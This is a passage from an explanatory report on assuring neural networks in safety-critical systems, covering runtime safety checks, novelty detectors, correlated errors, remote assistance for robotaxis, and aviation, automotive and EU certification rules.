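Next, the safety check calculates whether the shuttle could still stop in time after following the proposal for one more cycle. This requires a clear distance of at least

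d = v(c + r) + v²/(2b) + m,

where v is the speed, c the length of a cycle (0.1 seconds), r the delay before the brakes act (0.3 seconds), b the deceleration (5 m/s²) and m a safety margin (1 metre). At 10 m/s, d = 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 metres. If the nearest object is 40 metres away, a switch passes the network's command to the motors. If the object is only 14.5 metres away, the switch gives control to the fallback, which brakes. The shuttle then travels 3 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while braking, and stops 1.5 metres short of the object.

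The check works whatever caused the network's mistake, and its few lines of code can go through the same reviews and coverage tests as the thrust-reverser code. The designers also need a rule for when to return control to the network. If the switch returned it as soon as the check passed, the shuttle might alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating, so the designers might require the path to stay clear for several seconds first.

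### When a simple check is enough

The shuttle's check works only if the program's measurements and assumptions are right. On a wet road the brakes might achieve half the deceleration, which raises the required distance to 25 metres. A program that assumed a dry road would still wait to brake until the object was less than 15 metres away. If it started braking at 14.5 metres, the shuttle would hit the object at 6.5 m/s.

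*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) emphasises the need to know which states the backup can recover from. Engineers can calculate these states in advance, which keeps the check fast but usually means assuming bad conditions. A shuttle that always allowed for a wet road would brake unnecessarily in busy streets. Calculating the states during operation restricts the network less, but a small embedded processor may not finish in time.

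There must also be enough time to act once the danger is measurable. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, no check can stop a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s before it reaches the child. By the formula above, the shuttle would have to pass the van at no more than 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) to stop in time. The program needs to impose that limit before the scanner detects anyone.

Some dangers cannot be measured this way. The distance check would allow a car to pass a stopped school bus if the lane was clear. To enforce a rule about school buses, the checker must recognise one, which probably means adding another learned component to it. The same problem arises with the colour of a traffic light or a tumour in a medical scan.

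Finally, the fallback has to be safe. Stopping is usually safe for a shuttle on a quiet street, but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Designers can provide several fallbacks, such as slowing down, pulling over and stopping. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object, and at night it could also turn up its headlights.

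### A table of known errors

For a few networks, engineers can find every error in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the experimental collision-avoidance systems. As with ACAS Xu, a lookup table defines the right advice and networks reproduce it. The researchers ran every situation in the table through the networks and stored those that produced wrong advice in a separate table of exceptions. This second table is called a safety net when it is combined with the networks.

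In operation, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the original table, then searches the exceptions for it. If it is there, the program outputs the stored advice, and otherwise it outputs the network's.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct advice from the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
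| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice in every listed situation, even with a poor network, because a poor network only makes the table of exceptions longer. The researchers could train and test on the same data because there were no other situations to generalise to. Both systems answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for collision-avoidance systems of this kind because they update their advice only about once a second.

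The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the full ACAS X system, which needs 4 GiB or more, but theirs solve a much smaller problem. HorizontalCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain array with one byte of advice per situation would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the safety net. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB. They also warn that their figures are not size estimates for a certified system.

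The guarantee also covers only the listed situations. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced, so the program treats an intruder 4 degrees to the right as straight ahead. A 2021 design for part of ACAS Xu avoided this rounding. Its developers divided the possible situations into small boxes, used verifiers to check the network's advice throughout each box, and stored every box for which they had no proof. They did this only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

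Both designs depend on having a complete table of right answers. They suit networks that compress known answers, but not pedestrian detectors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers of a pedestrian detector can instead monitor its inputs. A novelty detector scores how much each image differs from the training data and triggers the fallback if the score is too high. The simplest method bases the score on the network's own confidence. Others compare the values in one of the network's layers with the values that training images produce there.

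Researchers test these methods on a mix of images from familiar and new categories. In 2024 Xu and colleagues reported results for a leading method on a network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The method gave a random new image a higher score than a random familiar one 96.5% of the time when the new images were very different from the training images, and 81.4% of the time when the new categories resembled familiar ones.

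Those percentages make the detectors look better than they would be in use, where designers must choose one threshold. The table shows the share of new images the method would catch if the scores followed bell curves of equal width.

| False alarms on familiar images | Very different images caught | Similar images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 35% |
| 1% | 60% | 14% |

A false alarm rate of 5% means 1.5 false alarms per second for a camera that records 30 images per second. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes, but this delays the response to a real novelty.

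The National Academies explain that such detectors miss novel inputs because a network learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a network can tell cars from lorries by length alone, one of its layers might represent a car as 4 and a lorry as 12. An overturned lorry is still 12 metres long, so it also produces 12, and a detector that reads this layer can't distinguish it from an upright lorry. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee that the data varies in every way that will matter.

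Training a separate model to estimate how typical an image is doesn't reliably solve the problem. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained several such models on small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures like those they had been trained on.

Novelty detectors are also difficult to test. Once developers have collected examples of something new, they usually want to train the network on them. They can keep some for testing, but the measured error rate applies in operation only if future novelties resemble these examples, which nobody can check before the system enters service. A detector that recognises when a car is leaving its operational design domain is easier to test, because engineers can list conditions such as snow and darkness and collect images of them. An alarm from a novelty detector is therefore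 a good reason to slow down, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the network will be right.

### When errors coincide

A monitor that misses some dangers can still be valuable if it catches most of the ones that the network misses. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the network misses).

Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If the monitor instead misses half of the pedestrians that the network misses, both miss one in 2,000, which is 50 times as many.

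Testing the monitor on its own would not reveal whether it tends to miss the same pedestrians as the network. If the network misses 1,000 of a million pedestrians, the monitor could miss 500 of those and 9,500 of the other 999,000, and its overall miss rate would still be one in 100. Developers need to test it on pedestrians the network misses. If it catches all of 300 such pedestrians, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for these cases. But finding 300 of them takes about 300,000 labelled pedestrians.

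Networks trained separately share many errors. In the ImageNet experiment on negative flips, the smaller network failed on about 30% of the images and the larger one on about 25%, including about 4% that the smaller one classified correctly. Both therefore failed on about 21%. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only 7.5%. The smaller network would have been a poor monitor, since it also failed on more than four-fifths of the images that the larger one got wrong. Wrong labels probably account for some of the overlap, and the networks had similar designs and the same training data. But Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that the more accurate language models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

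Programs written by people share errors too. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different programmers had written from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared errors. Nuclear engineers use different designs for the same reason, according to *GURU*. Darkness affects cameras but not laser scanners, though thick fog can impair both.

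A simple conventional checker allows a stronger argument than a second network does. Suppose the network fails on a share p of inputs, and q is the probability that the checker has any fault. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed in 2012 that the probability of both failing on a random input is then at most p × q. This limit does not require their errors to be independent, and it holds even if a faulty checker would fail on every input where the network fails. If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the limit is again one in 100,000.

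This argument doesn't work if the checker is a second network, because q is then close to 1. Bensalem and colleagues consider a perfect network unlikely for any real-world application. Even for a conventional checker, q is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it has to account for the chance that the requirements are wrong, for example because they assume the road is dry.

### Remote assistants and safety drivers

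Robotaxi companies also use people as a fallback. Koopman identifies four requirements for remote assistance. The car must request help when it needs it, and the assistant must understand the situation and have enough time and control to resolve it. Companies also have to keep the assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often cannot correct them.

Remote assistance is too slow to serve as an emergency brake. Waymo says that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and a car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in five seconds. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance to the car. In Santa Monica, one of its cars braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

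Remote assistance is more useful when the vehicle can wait safely. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Senator Edward Markey that a lorry whose request goes unanswered should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. But many vehicles may need help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If a tenth of the cars requested help together and each request took 20 seconds, the last car would wait well over a minute. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that answers were delayed, and some of the cars blocked traffic.

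Outsiders can't tell how much the service depends on remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they needed an answer from an assistant every 100 miles and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, assistants would give 40 wrong answers a week.

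The companies reply that their cars can reject unsafe advice. This helps most when the car can check the advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can measure the danger and wait, as a car does in one of Waymo's videos. But if the software can't tell whether a traffic light is red, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The same applies to the school bus in Austin that a remote assistant misidentified.

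Markey's office also criticises delays in the connection, which average between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that disclosed them. Such a delay hardly matters when a stationary car needs someone to identify a bus, but it matters more when a person steers remotely. Tesla told the senator that its staff may do this as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

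A safety driver inside the car has no connection delay, but may not be paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver had been looking at a phone until about a second before it. Even in calm conditions, drivers in a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. A designer who relies on a safety driver therefore has to ensure that the driver keeps watching and that the car remains safe during the handover.

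### Modular and end-to-end driving systems

A system's architecture affects how many places engineers can add checks. In a modular system, one component turns sensor data into a list of objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. Engineers can check the list against a laser scan, each prediction against what happens a second later, and the path against distance rules. They can also give each learned component its own novelty detector, as the National Academies recommend.

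Engineers can still check the inputs and outputs of an end-to-end system. But to check whether the planned path would hit someone, they need a separate people detector, which means building part of a modular system anyway.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended the end-to-end approach in October 2025, arguing that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined and that human preferences are very hard to write down as rules. For example, if a car reaches a large puddle and the oncoming lane is empty, people can easily see that it is better to drive around the puddle, but a programmer would struggle to specify how much discomfort justifies using the other lane. An object list might also record a pedestrian's position and speed but omit the useful detail that she is looking at her phone.

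Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, prefers to combine learned components with explicit rules. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argued in 2024 that a network trained to imitate drivers can't tell common but wrong behaviour from rare but right behaviour. If most drivers roll through stop signs, the network will learn to do the same. Mobileye also develops separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems, because the chance that both fail is much lower than the chance that either does, though how much lower depends on how often their errors coincide.

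In December 2025, Waymo described a driving system that it says keeps the benefits of end-to-end training without giving up safety checks. Developers can train the whole system together, with components exchanging internal numbers that people can't read. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check the planned path while the car is driving.

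All three companies are defending products they sell or operate, and crash figures for whole services can't show which architecture is safer. Tesla's network can also output a readable map of its surroundings, but how much an assessor can check using readable outputs depends on whether the planned path depends on them. Engineers can test this by deleting a pedestrian from the object list and seeing whether the path changes. In a modular system whose planner uses only that list, the car should no longer slow down for the pedestrian. If the path stays the same, the network must be getting the information some other way, so a correct object list doesn't guarantee that the path takes the pedestrian into account.

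## How regulators and standards now treat learned components

The most detailed published procedure for approving a neural network comes from aviation and builds on the way engineers already develop aircraft software. They work down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for one program and then to its code, and then back up, testing the program, the equipment that runs it and finally the aircraft. A diagram of this process looks like a V. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the process to machine learning in 2020, turning the V into a W, as their report *CoDANN II* (2021) recounts. Developers go down from the requirements through the data to training, up to check the trained model, down again to convert it for the aircraft's computer, and up to check the installed version.

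### The W-shaped process

The table follows the process in EASA's machine learning guidance (concept paper, Issue 02). The last column is a rough match, because the objectives for networks and for hand-written code don't correspond one to one.

| Step | Main evidence | Nearest equivalent for hand-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Reviewed requirements for the function, its operating conditions and its data | Software requirements, with data requirements in place of the most detailed ones |
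| Data management | Records of sources, labels and processing; checks for completeness and representativeness | Review of the detailed requirements, and trace links |
| Training | Architecture, settings, training curves, limit on the loss of accuracy in operation | Design description, coding rules and source code |
| Checking the trained model | Results on separate test data, stability and robustness tests | Code review and unit tests |
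| Implementation | List of conversions and their effects; ordinary evidence for the inference program | Compilation |
| Checking on the target hardware | The same test data on the aircraft's computer, then tests with real sensors | Tests of the compiled program on the target |
| Final check of the verification | Coverage of the requirements and of all pairs of operating conditions | Structural coverage |

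For a system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, developers start with the limit from the safety analysis, which is at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. They describe the operating conditions down to details such as camera blur from vibration, and experts review the description. They then write requirements for the data, such as image resolution and label accuracy, rather than dividing the original requirement further. If they later discover that glare on wet signs matters, they have to record it as a new requirement and report it to the safety engineers, who may not have considered it.

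Traceability applies to the data, because nobody can trace a requirement to a weight. Developers can trace each image to its source and make every step of its preparation repeatable. They also divide the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set kept for the end. EASA suggests that in safety-related applications the test set should share no data point with the other two. Read literally, this allows almost identical neighbouring video frames from one landing approach to go into different sets. Dividing the images by airport would make the sets far more independent.

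Before training, the developers write down the architecture, the training algorithm, how they will set the initial weights and which results they will accept. After training, they run the network on the test set and change its inputs slightly to check whether its answers stay stable. They also test it with bad weather, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial examples. EASA calls formal proofs promising for this purpose but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. If the network does badly and the developers go back to the data to improve it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

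Developers put the inference program through the ordinary software process. For the network, they list every conversion, state in advance how far the installed version's outputs may differ from the trained network's, and rerun the test set on the aircraft's computer. EASA's existing hardware guidance doesn't account for the peculiarities of graphics processors, so networks that need one face a gap in that guidance that is unrelated to learning.

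Developers who reuse an approved network without retraining it have to repeat only some of this work. If they use it at a new airport, they need new data, labels and model tests. If they move it to a new computer, they have to repeat the implementation steps, but most of the evidence about data and training remains valid.

### 124 billion examples

One of EASA's objectives has no real equivalent for hand-written code. Developers must give a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network will do in operation than it did in development. A classical formula in the guidance puts the gap below

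√((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The number d measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that the model could learn to label in every possible way. For a network with a million weights, d could easily be a million. To guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point, its developers would need about 124 billion training examples.

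EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests getting a bound from test data instead. A standard formula for this is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of independent test examples and ε the permitted gap. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 15,000, whatever the size of the network. That is practical, but it turns the objective into ordinary testing. Like the 3/n rule, it also holds only if the test data match real operation.

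### Levels C and D

EASA will at first accept networks trained by supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) only at software Levels C and D. Unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, is limited to Level D. A learned component can therefore support functions whose failure would be major or minor, but not hazardous or catastrophic. The sign detector qualifies because the analysis classes a missing alert as minor.

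In conventional systems, designers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component backs it up. EASA doesn't allow such reductions for the parts of a learned component, so a monitor of the kind described earlier could apparently make an aircraft safer without making the network it monitors acceptable in a Level A function.

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives. The paper is not law, and EASA applies it through documents written for individual projects. It covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them under human supervision. EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that act with nobody present, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses written rules). The comment period closed on 12 August 2026.

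Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace, the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for the same two kinds of system as Issue 02. They are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. That proposal appears to be late, because EASA's account of its AI work for a September 2026 conference includes only the 2025 proposal.

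### ED-324 and the FAA

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C, so a developer can prepare one set of software evidence for both. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a similar standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two organizations aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

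The draft also uses a W-shaped process. Its first issue is for models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use, and the committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, says that the first issue covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA worries that the first issue will come too late to support the new European rules.

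The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers work. It would rather have evidence about the network they install. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry that applicants should set requirements for six characteristics and show that the installed system meets them:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- what the model does inside and outside its ODD
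- the statistical error to expect in use
- the level of confidence in the outputs
- how much a small change of input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The objection has force, because developers can follow every step of a process and still produce a poor network. But the FAA's measurements depend on the process too. A measured error of 1% means little unless the developers can show from records of their work that they didn't train on the test images.

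The FAA has no general rules for learned components. Under its 2024 roadmap, it considers them project by project, starting with low-criticality functions and models that stay fixed after approval. It settles new questions with each applicant in an "issue paper", which records the agreed way of showing compliance. This gives early applicants a route to approval, but a company that sells in both the US and Europe may have to prepare its evidence twice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

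### Cars, factories and the AI Act

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a coding error or a broken sensor. A second car standard, ISO 21448 of 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a detector working as designed may mistake a drifting plastic bag for an obstacle and make the car brake hard. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design, or restrict its use, until the known hazardous scenarios pose an acceptable risk. Then they search for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Koopman's arithmetic about rare surprises shows how difficult that argument is.

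ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the datasets, test the model, plan how to monitor it on the road, and write an argument that the evidence is sufficient. A PAS is a provisional specification that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

For industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI by technology and by use. It has the classes I and II that appear in the draft of IEC 61508, plus a class III for AI that no known set of methods can make safe enough. The uses run from A, where AI is part of the safety system, to D, where it is isolated and can't affect safety. A pedestrian detector that stops a factory vehicle belongs to A, while the same detector counting visitors on a separate computer belongs to D. The document is a technical report with no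 binding requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the EU must take them into account when it makes rules under its aviation and vehicle laws, as in NPA 2025-07. The duties do apply directly to medical devices that use AI and need an outside assessment. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the duties in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for separately listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus also amends the EU's machinery regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

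| | EASA, Issue 02 | ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | EU AI Act, high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers specify | Function, ODD and data | Safety requirements from vehicle hazards and scenarios | Desired properties, and methods for each | Intended purpose, risks and accuracy |
| Data evidence | Complete, representative, traceable, with a separate test set | Datasets specified, checked and maintained | Data quality as a source of risk | Relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible |
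| Testing | Trained and installed versions, including robustness | Known hazardous scenarios, and a search for unknown ones | Existing methods adapted to AI | Against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Explanation | Separate objectives for engineers and users | One kind of supporting evidence | One desirable property among several | Enough for users to interpret the output |
| Highest level | C at first | No stated ceiling | No SIL assigned; no sufficient methods for class III | No levels within "high-risk" |

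Only EASA limits how critical a function a learned component may perform. A carmaker can propose a network even for an ASIL D function, but must persuade an assessor that the evidence is sufficient, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much is enough. In the United States there may be no assessor, because manufacturers certify their own cars to federal safety standards, which contain no test for a pedestrian-detecting network.

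### An argument for one detector

A safety case puts this kind of persuasion into a document that others can challenge. Two guides deal with learned components in particular. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, was first published in 2020. It requires developers to argue that the vehicle is safe but sets no pass marks, and it gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls they might otherwise miss. AMLAS, from the University of York (2021), is a method for making the part of the argument that concerns the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each has a template for the argument.

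Suppose the developers of the driverless shuttle want to use a pedestrian detector in daylight on one route. Their hazard analysis allows the shuttle to miss at most one in 100,000 people who step into its path. They divide this limit between the detector, which may miss one person in 1,000, and the laser scanner's emergency brake, which may miss one in 100 of the people the detector misses.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
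|---|---|---|
| The limits are right | Hazard analysis of the route | A new school has opened beside it |
| The test data represent the route | A year of daytime recordings | Only ten of the encounters involve a wheelchair user |
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | Developers used the same encounters to choose between versions |
| The brake misses at most 1 in 100 of the people the detector misses | 300 trials with dummies and the detector switched off, without a failure | All the dummies were standing |
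| The installed detector is the one they tested | Matching outputs on the shuttle's computer | An update has replaced it |

If no valid objection remains, the two test results support the overall limit. Each result has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence that both are right is at least 90%, not 95%.

Some of the objections are serious. Ten encounters without a miss only show, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 26% of wheelchair users. The objection about the dummies is more serious, because a person who has fallen may lie below the scanner's beam and also look unlike anyone in the detector's training data. The detector and the brake would then tend to miss the same people, and the shuttle could far exceed the limit. The developers could answer this with further test-track trials that use dummies lying on the road, though the laser scanner might fail them.

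### Objectives or arguments

Supporters of prescribed objectives, such as the 71 in DO-178C, can point to aviation's safety record. Every applicant knows what to deliver, an assessor can see if an item is missing, and persuasive writing gives an applicant no advantage. But the approach depends on the list being right, and developers can complete it without asking whether the product is safe. The flight-control software MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX did what its requirements specified. It pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

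Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He also found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format encourages this mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended trying to show that it is unsafe instead.

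A compromise that the FAA, NASA and industry have worked on replaces the long list with three properties that the developer must argue for. The stated behaviour must be what the system needs, the product must behave as stated, and anything else the product does must be harmless. The third property is the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything else the network does.

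The case for requiring a safety argument is stronger for learned components than for hand-written code. A fixed list of requirements works if experience has shown that products which satisfy it are safe, and there is hardly any such experience with neural networks. Even EASA lets the applicant choose the acceptable level for many measurements, though the applicant must justify the choice. But a developer can too easily write an argument that avoids mentioning missing evidence, so a minimum list of requirements is also valuable. Neither the argument nor the list protects anyone unless a competent person who doesn't work for the developer has the time and authority to reject what the developer submits.

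### What regulators have approved

Regulators have approved many products with learned components, but mostly where a single error does limited harm or someone else can catch it. The clearest aviation example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is at Level D and uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. The agreement, which they identify by its FAA project number, settles what evidence the equipment needs but doesn't itself approve installation. They also expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA mentioned none in its September 2026 account.

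The records are fullest in medicine, where the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions.

| Function | Authority and year | If the network is wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image | FDA, 2018 | Treatment may start late; negative patients return in 12 months | Trial with 900 patients at 10 clinics |
| ContaCT: alerts a specialist to a possible stroke | FDA, 2018 | The usual reading of the scan still takes place | 300 past scans, and a comparison of alert times |
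| Drive Pilot: drives a Mercedes in motorway traffic | German vehicle authority, 2021 | Possible collision; other sensors and a driver who can take over | Safety audit, track tests and road tests of the whole system |

In the IDx-DR trial, the software detected the disease in 173 (87%) of the 198 patients who had it and whose results could be analysed. The FDA could accept the missed cases because it weighs benefits against risks, and many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined. When an aircraft can do without a function, an aviation authority has no comparable benefit to weigh against the function's risks.

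Drive Pilot is the most safety-critical of the three. The German authority first approved it for speeds up to 60 km/h, and in 2024 for up to 95 km/h. The authority approved the whole driving system under a United Nations regulation and has not published a separate assessment of any neural network in it. The approval shows that a regulator will accept a system in which other parts check the learned components, but it does not give other developers a figure for how reliable such a network has to be.

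### General-purpose models

A large general-purpose model, such as a language model, fits badly into all of these schemes. One of Issue 02's objectives for bought-in models requires the applicant to identify unneeded functions and prepare to deactivate them. That is feasible for a library with separate routines. But a language model used only to suggest radio frequencies to a pilot can also write poetry, and both abilities depend on the same weights, so nobody knows how to remove one cleanly. The applicant also needs evidence about how the supplier trained the model. If the supplier's documents are insufficient, the applicant must meet the training objectives independently, which is hardly possible without the training data.

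EASA includes language models in the scope of its AI roadmap, but Issue 02 doesn't cover them, and its 2025 proposal leaves generative AI for later. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a language model inside a safety function would probably belong to class III. Separately, the EU AI Act has since August 2025 required suppliers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them and to summarise the training data. Suppliers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These documents may help an applicant, but they describe a general-purpose model, so they can't show that it performs a particular safety function reliably.

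Developers have more success when they first narrow the model to a specific task. In 2025 the FDA cleared software that flags possible rib fractures on scans. Its maker, Aidoc, says it built the software on a general model for medical images. The FDA assessed fracture detection, which can be checked against a test set with known answers, rather than everything the underlying model might be able to do. EASA's guidance similarly permits developers to retrain an existing model for a new task if they meet the objectives for data, training and testing again.

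General-purpose models can also help build a safety-critical system without becoming part of it, for example by writing code or labelling images. EASA's September 2026 paper applies the usual rule for development tools to such models, so they may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks their output. A full check is practical for a C routine, but checking a million labels takes almost as long as writing them, so developers will be tempted to check only a sample.
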